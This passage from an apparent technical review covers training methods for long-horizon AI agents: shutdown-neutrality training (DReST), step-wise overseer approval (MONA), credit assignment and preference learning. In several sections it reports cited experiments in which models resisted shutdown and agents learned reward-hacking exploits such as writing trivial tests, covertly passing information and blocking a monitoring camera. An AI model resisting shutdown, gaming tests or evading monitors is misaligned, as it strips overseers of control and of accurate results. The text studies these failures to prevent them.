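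The later version of the study uses a better test of 500 questions like the one about the speech. Both models had trained only on questions with certain outcomes.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of questions on which influencing was the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
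| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

Both averages ended well below one half, so the models had learned to do more than choose at random. Further tests suggest that they had learned different things. Qwen was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, as neutrality predicts, and favoured influencing it when doing so improved the score at every length. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases, which suggests that it had learned a cruder rule of leaving shutdown alone.

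A 0.30 probability of paying for a delay is still high for a safety mechanism. An agent with ten independent chances to do so would pay at least once 97% of the time. Always choosing the likelier option would remove most of this risk, but also the randomness that DReST trains. The models were answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do while carrying out a long task.

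### The price of ignoring length

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 1,000 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 500.5 coins on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score, because it collects every coin available at whichever length it chooses. Thorstad compares this to a person who reasons that he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

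As the longer run becomes more valuable, the number of lost coins grows without limit. But with two lengths, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability loses, on average, at most half of the coins it could have collected. The share lost can be larger with more lengths. If only one of ten lengths is valuable, an agent that chooses evenly among them picks it a tenth of the time.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley thinks neutral agents can still be useful in that everyday sense, because they behave much like agents that are certain they can't affect when they will shut down. This behavior is fine for drafting a speech, but less suitable for a task that requires the agent to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the can-collecting robot may refuse to recharge, because for any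 given length of run, recharging leaves less time to collect cans. The designer would have to exclude flat batteries from the definition of shutdown, and then make sure that the robot couldn't use the exception to avoid a real shutdown.

Whether such training is worth its drawbacks also depends on how readily agents resist shutdown without it. Thorstad cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided it between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut these rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Google DeepMind researchers found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instruction explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that models would resist when a catastrophe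 was at stake. They are equally weak evidence that models wouldn't, since the task was harmless and the models had no strong reason to continue.

### Judging each step on its own

A contrasting approach makes the agent's objective more local. Google DeepMind researchers proposed one such method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in 2025. An overseer judges how good each step seems for the long term, and training reinforces the step according to that judgement and its immediate reward. Later events don't change the step's reward, so the discount factor is in effect 0 and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

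Suppose a model writes tests for a computer program, then writes the program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always passes with trivial ones. Ordinary training also uses this final reward to reinforce the first step, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the only reward for the first step is the overseer's approval, which might be 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones. The model then learns to write thorough tests, and it learns separately to write programs that pass them.

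The overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick. If an early step prepares for a later exploit but looks no better than the alternatives, the agent gets no extra reward for it, even if the exploit succeeds. The same should apply to resisting shutdown. Training doesn't reward an agent for copying itself to another computer today so that it is still running tomorrow, unless the overseer approves of the copying.

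The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, language models wrote tests and then code, much as in the example. In the second, language models handled loan applications in two steps and could covertly pass information about the applicant from the first step to the second. The third was a grid in which an agent could block a camera that monitored its work. Ordinary training produced the multi-step exploit in each setting, and MONA largely prevented it. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the tasks were simple, and the designers knew which exploit to look for.

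MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the point of the early steps. AlphaZero found new openings in Go because a win many moves later could reinforce them. A MONA agent would have learned such an opening only if its overseer already thought it promising. Someone also has to judge every step, which takes a lot of effort in long tasks. If the overseer learns from how earlier runs turned out, its judgments improve, but it can also learn to approve exploits that fooled it. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step.

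### Evidence that would decide between them

DReST and MONA guard against different failures. A neutral agent may still cheat or deceive people within a run of a given length, as long as it doesn't give anything up to change the length. MONA's training gives an agent no incentive to carry out plans that its overseer doesn't understand, but it doesn't prevent the agent from having preferences about shutdown. The agent could learn such preferences from an overseer who approves of steps that keep it running.

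Researchers have so far tested the two methods on different tasks, so the results can't be compared directly. A fairer experiment would train separate copies of one capable model on the same long tasks, using ordinary rewards, DReST or MONA. Each task would include an exploit that takes several steps and a way to delay shutdown. Delaying shutdown would lower the score by an amount that varied from nothing to a large share of it. The experiment would measure how often each copy used the exploit, how often it delayed shutdown and how much useful work it did in total, not only as a fraction of what was possible at the trajectory length it chose.

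Two variations would be especially informative. The first would make the steps harder for the overseer to understand. If MONA agents lose much of their ability while DReST agents keep theirs, long-horizon training with neutrality looks better. The second would offer ways of avoiding shutdown that look nothing like the training examples. If DReST agents start giving up resources to use them while MONA agents ignore them, the local objective is safer. If both use them, neither kind of training has changed the relevant preferences.

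## Training long-horizon language agents on whole-trajectory scores

Most research on training language models for long tasks uses a simpler reward than DReST or MONA. Over many turns, the model writes a message or command and receives a reply from a website, search engine or other software. At the end it gets a single score, R(τ), for the whole trajectory τ, often 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

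This looks like a departure from per-step reward, but whether it is one depends on what the agent's state includes.

### Late rewards and non-Markovian rewards

A late reward is easy to mistake for a non-Markovian one. The reward for checkmate in chess is Markovian because it depends only on the final position, even though it comes after dozens of moves. A non-Markovian reward can also come immediately, such as a penalty for the can-collecting robot's fourth risky search of the day, which depends on the three earlier searches.

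A language agent's state can be unusually complete. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, define it as the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has written so far. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the full history of messages and replies, including any remaining budget. They write the final score as a per-step reward, which is R(τ) for the last token and 0 for every earlier one. The last state and action contain the whole transcript, so any score computable from the transcript is a per-step reward on the last step, including the two-floor rule, a hard spending cap and a logarithmic utility.

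A language model can respond the same way to two transcripts that differ only in irrelevant details, so it doesn't need a separate value for each history, as an agent with a table of values does. This makes the full history a workable state as long as it fits in the model's context, the text the model can read at once. Like any record of a single run, though, the full history can't express modal objectives or variance penalties.

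### When the agent loses its history

Many long tasks don't fit in the context. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou et al., 2026) builds a separate prompt for each step from the current situation, without the full history, to keep prompts short and training stable. The agent writes a plan at the start and sees it at every step, but the plan can't record what happens later. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) uses compaction, in which the model replaces earlier messages with a summary when the context reaches a set length. In both cases, the score can depend on events the agent no longer sees, and it is then non-Markovian relative to the agent's state.

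Suppose an agent arranges a trip with a $1,000 spending cap. It first books a hotel, which costs $300 or $800 with equal probability. Compaction then leaves a summary that includes the booking but not its price. The agent now chooses between a $500 flight and a $200 coach. A trip within the cap scores 1 with the flight or 0.6 with the coach, and any trip over the cap scores 0.

| Policy | Hotel cost $300 | Hotel cost $800 | Average score |
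|---|---|---|---|
| Always fly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always take the coach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fly only after the cheaper hotel | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Without the price, the agent can't follow the third policy, and choosing at random gives an average score between 0.5 and 0.6. The same summary followed by the same flight booking scores 1 in one run and 0 in another. The grader has the whole transcript and scores both runs correctly. Adding the price to the summary would give the agent the information it lacks.

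Training might teach the agent to include that number in its summaries, since Yin and colleagues train the model on them as well as on its other messages. But including the price helps only if the agent already uses it to choose transport, and the agent can't learn to use it until the summaries include it. Software could instead add the running total to every prompt, much as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget.

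Scoring each session separately can also miss a breach of a limit that spans several sessions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, distinguishes an episode, which is one attempt at a task, from a session, which is one continuous period of interaction. If the $1,000 cap applies to a whole month and the agent spends $300 in each of four sessions, it exceeds the cap by $200. A grader who scores one session at a time would still give all four full marks, because each transcript shows a total well within the cap. Improving the agent's memory doesn't fix this, because the grader also needs the running total.

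### Why one final score is hard to learn from

Even if the state is complete, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned the score. Researchers call this credit assignment. A standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage of

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

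If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. It applies an attempt's advantage to every step in it, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as strongly as the decisive step, and it discourages good steps in failed attempts.

These errors average out slowly over many attempts. If one action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, the agent needs about 5,000 attempts with the action and 5,000 without it before the difference in success rate is twice its standard error.

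If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, found that this was common early in training. In their sample from a small model, 96.5% of attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups had no successful attempts. Yet human annotators and a language model found useful information in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts, such as a correctly executed command or some measurable progress.

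Length can also make training unstable. Algorithms usually update a model on attempts by a slightly older version of it, and small differences in the probability of each token compound over an attempt. If the new version is 0.1% more likely to write each token, it is 2.7 times as likely to write the first 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 times as likely to write the first 10,000. Cai and colleagues found that GRPO eventually collapsed as responses grew longer. Correcting for this compounding kept training stable, but they tested the correction on mathematics and coding problems, not on agents that interact with an environment.

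### Dividing the score among steps

One remedy is to judge each step with hindsight. The method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the model a successful ending and calculates how probable each earlier action looks given that ending. It divides each probability by the average for the attempt and gives extra credit to steps with a high ratio. If the task is to find a red lamp, searching for "lamp", reading the delivery terms and selecting red might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, which give ratios of 1.29, 0.43 and 1.29.

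In the theory behind this method, the denominator is the probability of the action without hindsight, so an action the agent would have taken anyway has a ratio of 1 and gets no extra credit. That probability is hard to calculate, so Tan and colleagues use the attempt's average instead. As a result, their method can give extra credit to steps that were merely obvious.

Zhang and colleagues use rubrics instead. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. During training, a step gets a reward if it reveals relevant evidence or completes part of the task, and a penalty if the environment can't execute it. Xue and colleagues have the agent review its own attempt and subtract 0.1 from the reward of any step that neither followed the plan nor helped.

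All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop is a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Study | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
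| Xue and colleagues | 79.3 | 93.1 | 71.5 | 84.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83.3 | 94.5 | 75.0 | 83.8 |

Each method clearly improves on GRPO. The studies can't show which method is best, because GRPO's own success rate differs by up to nine points between them. Xue and colleagues' gains also come partly from planning. When they added only the self-judged penalties to a smaller model, its success rate rose from 79.0% to 81.9% on ALFWorld and from 64.0% to 66.7% on WebShop. Tan and colleagues' agents needed about 5.8 steps per WebShop task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, which suggests that the agents had learned to skip unhelpful steps.

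Yin and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer questions that require several facts. When their agent summarizes its history, it also cites the turns that produced important evidence. The algorithm then compares the citations across attempts at the same question and rescales the advantages:

- In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit. It gets even more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, but no extra credit if a failed attempt cites one.
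- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a similar turn.

They trained two models on 747 questions and tested them on 83 others, with three training runs for each main method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 27.7 |
| Summaries, same credit for every turn | 36.9 | 32.1 |
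| ECHO, the strongest competitor | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit without the larger penalties | 34.9 | 26.5 |

The test had only 83 questions, and the larger model's lead over ECHO is fewer than five of them, so the evidence is stronger for the smaller model. The last row suggests that repeated failures were especially informative. Without the larger penalties, the smaller model searched too much and didn't learn to commit to an answer.

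These benchmarks score only the final result. They show that dividing credit helps agents complete tasks, but they don't test whether an agent can learn a rule about its whole run, such as a spending cap.

### When step rewards change the objective

Rewards for individual steps can make an objective easier to learn, but they can also change it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified the safe form in 1999. As Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, summarize the result, an added reward is certain to preserve optimal behaviour only if it has the form

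γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the potential, gives each state a number. The intermediate potentials cancel over a run of T steps, so the additions contribute

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If Φ is 0 wherever a run can end, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the whole ordering of policies stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues use two rubric rewards. One is a difference of potentials, where Φ is the total value of the checklist items completed so far. They don't set Φ to 0 at the end, so the agent keeps the bonus. Suppose completing the whole checklist is worth 0.5 and there is no discounting. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and completes half the checklist scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. A policy that succeeds only 50% of the time but completes the whole checklist scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the bonus ranks the less successful policy higher. The other rubric reward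 is a plain bonus, which an agent can collect repeatedly by satisfying the same item again.

Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the order, but it would also remove the benefit in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose two attempts continue from the same page and only one finds the right product, but both later fail. The first earns 0.25 for the discovery and loses 0.25 at the end, so both total 0 from that page onwards, and an algorithm that compares complete attempts can't distinguish them. The checklist helps here because it changes the objective. A potential that ends at 0 can still help an algorithm that learns from estimates of the next few steps' value, because that algorithm can update before the final correction.

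Rescaling credit can also mislead the agent, even though it adds no reward. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1. The averages are 0.2 and 0. If the algorithm doubles the credit for the second action's successes, its average rises to 0.5, and training favours the worse action. Comparing citations across successes and failures reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The final score therefore has to remain the test of whether training worked, whatever signals the agent learned from.

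### Learning the score from people

For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the final score, so researchers learn one from human choices. They show a person two trajectories, or short clips of them, and ask which is better. A common model gives each clip a score and assumes that

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Under a logistic model of choice, a clip that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The simplest score is the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing it. Partial return is convenient because the agent can maximize the same rewards that explain the choices.

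A sum of per-step rewards can't represent every preference. If a person judges runs by the two-floor rule, the model's best fit gives all four possible runs equal scores and predicts every choice with 50% probability, because no per-step reward can rank both acceptable runs above both unacceptable ones. Language-model training usually avoids this limit because its reward models score a whole text with one number. *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert's chapter in a book on learning from human feedback, describes a different weakness. People's preferences drift, even while they label a long series of examples, but the usual methods treat the labels as independent.

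Partial return also leaves out what a person expects to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot starts on the second square of a seven-square corridor, the treasure is on the seventh, and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip the robot takes one step left, and in the other it takes two steps right.

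| How the person judges | One step left | Two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward in the clip | −1 | −2 |
| Summed reward plus expected future, if the corridor ends in walls | −7 | −5 |
| Summed reward plus expected future, if leaving on the left leads to the right end | −2 | −5 |

The second and third rows use the bootstrapped return, which adds the value the person expects from the clip's last state. A person who believes in the shortcut prefers the clip that goes left, though both people want only the treasure.

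A third model, cumulative advantage, scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available one. It also reflects the person's beliefs, but the agent has to assume that those beliefs are correct. If the agent knows about the walls and sees someone choose the left clip, it infers that something on the left is valuable. With bootstrapped return, the agent can attribute the choice to a high expected future value and still learn that only the treasure matters.

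Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together explain all of a person's choices between clips, the reward function correctly represents the person's goal. This holds even if the person's beliefs are wrong. It also holds for people who judge clips by partial return, because that is the special case in which every expected future value is 0. But an agent that assumes partial return can fail with people who also consider expected future value, because it can mistake the future rewards they expect for immediate ones.

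They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and emerge on the opposite side. After about 15,000 choices between short clips, the method had learned nearly the same reward from each person, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the expected future values then cancelled out. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people choose that way.

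Bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs, but it doesn't help with the two-floor rule because one of its two assumptions is that a per-step reward can represent the person's goal.

### Whether agents learn to remember

If an agent could learn what to remember using only the final score, the designer wouldn't have to specify its memory. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested how well agents do this in three small simulated environments. They compared five agents, each with a different kind of neural memory, with one that had none, and trained each with and without a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. They repeated the training ten times for every combination.

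In the first environment, the agent had to follow an invisible path to a goal. Each wrong step sent it back to the start, but the path stayed the same for the rest of the run, so an agent that remembered its mistakes could learn the route by trial and error. The table gives success rates for four of the agents. Only the second column includes an exploration bonus.

| Memory | Goal reward only | Goal reward and exploration bonus | Extra reward for progress | Extra reward for revisiting squares | Small penalty for wrong steps |
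|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% | 3% | 0% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% | 7% | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% | 2% | 0% |

No agent learned to use its memory well when rewarded only for reaching the goal. Rewarding progress along the path helped all the agents with memory, especially those with the two newer designs, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet. An equally frequent reward for revisiting known squares made them worse, so the behavior the extra reward encouraged mattered more than how often the agent received it.

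The last column shows what can go wrong when training an agent with a penalty on spending or risk. The penalty for a wrong step was only 1/128 of the reward for reaching the goal, and an agent that knew the path would never incur it. Yet every agent learned to stay where it was safe and never reached the goal. An agent with a spending cap could similarly learn to buy nothing. Adding an exploration bonus brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between 55% and 59%.

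The goal reward in this environment is Markov, and Malegaonkar and colleagues show that a one-state reward machine can reproduce it. Although the agent needs memory to find the goal, the reward can be calculated without it. In their third environment, the reward itself depended on the past, because the agent had to repeat a list of ten symbols in reverse order. Two older designs, including GRU, succeeded about 90% of the time, while RetNet never did, so a design that remembers well in one task may not do so in another.

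The experiment is good evidence that a small network doesn't reliably learn what to remember from a final score. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can already summarize and add up prices before this kind of training begins. The experiment used reward machines only to analyse the tasks, so it didn't test whether giving an agent the machine's state would have worked better than letting it learn its own memory.

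### A test of explicit specification

A direct test would use the travel agent with the spending cap, on tasks long enough to require several compactions. Four copies of the same model would train on the same number of attempts, and a grader would score every attempt from its full transcript. The copies would differ in two ways:

| | Score only at the end | Penalty also at the moment of overspending |
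|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own summaries | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Software adds the amount spent to every prompt | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

The final score for copies 2 and 4 would leave out the penalty they had already received, so that all four copies have the same objective. Copy 1 has only the transcript-level score, while copy 4 has the explicit specification, with both the memory and the immediate reward of a reward machine. Copies 2 and 3 would show which of the two matters. The test tasks would use caps, prices and lengths that the agents hadn't met in training. Researchers would measure completed trips as well as overspending, because an agent that buys nothing never overspends. They would need about 2,300 test runs per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overspending from 2% of runs to 1%.

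Explicit specification would beat the transcript-level score if copy 4 overspent less often than copy 1 while completing at least as many trips, and if more training didn't close the gap. If copy 1 learned to record its spending and caught up, explicit specification would only have saved training time. If there was a gap, repeating the test with the full transcript always in context would show whether copy 1 had lacked information, in which case the gap would disappear, or hadn't learned to use the information it had, in which case the gap would remain.
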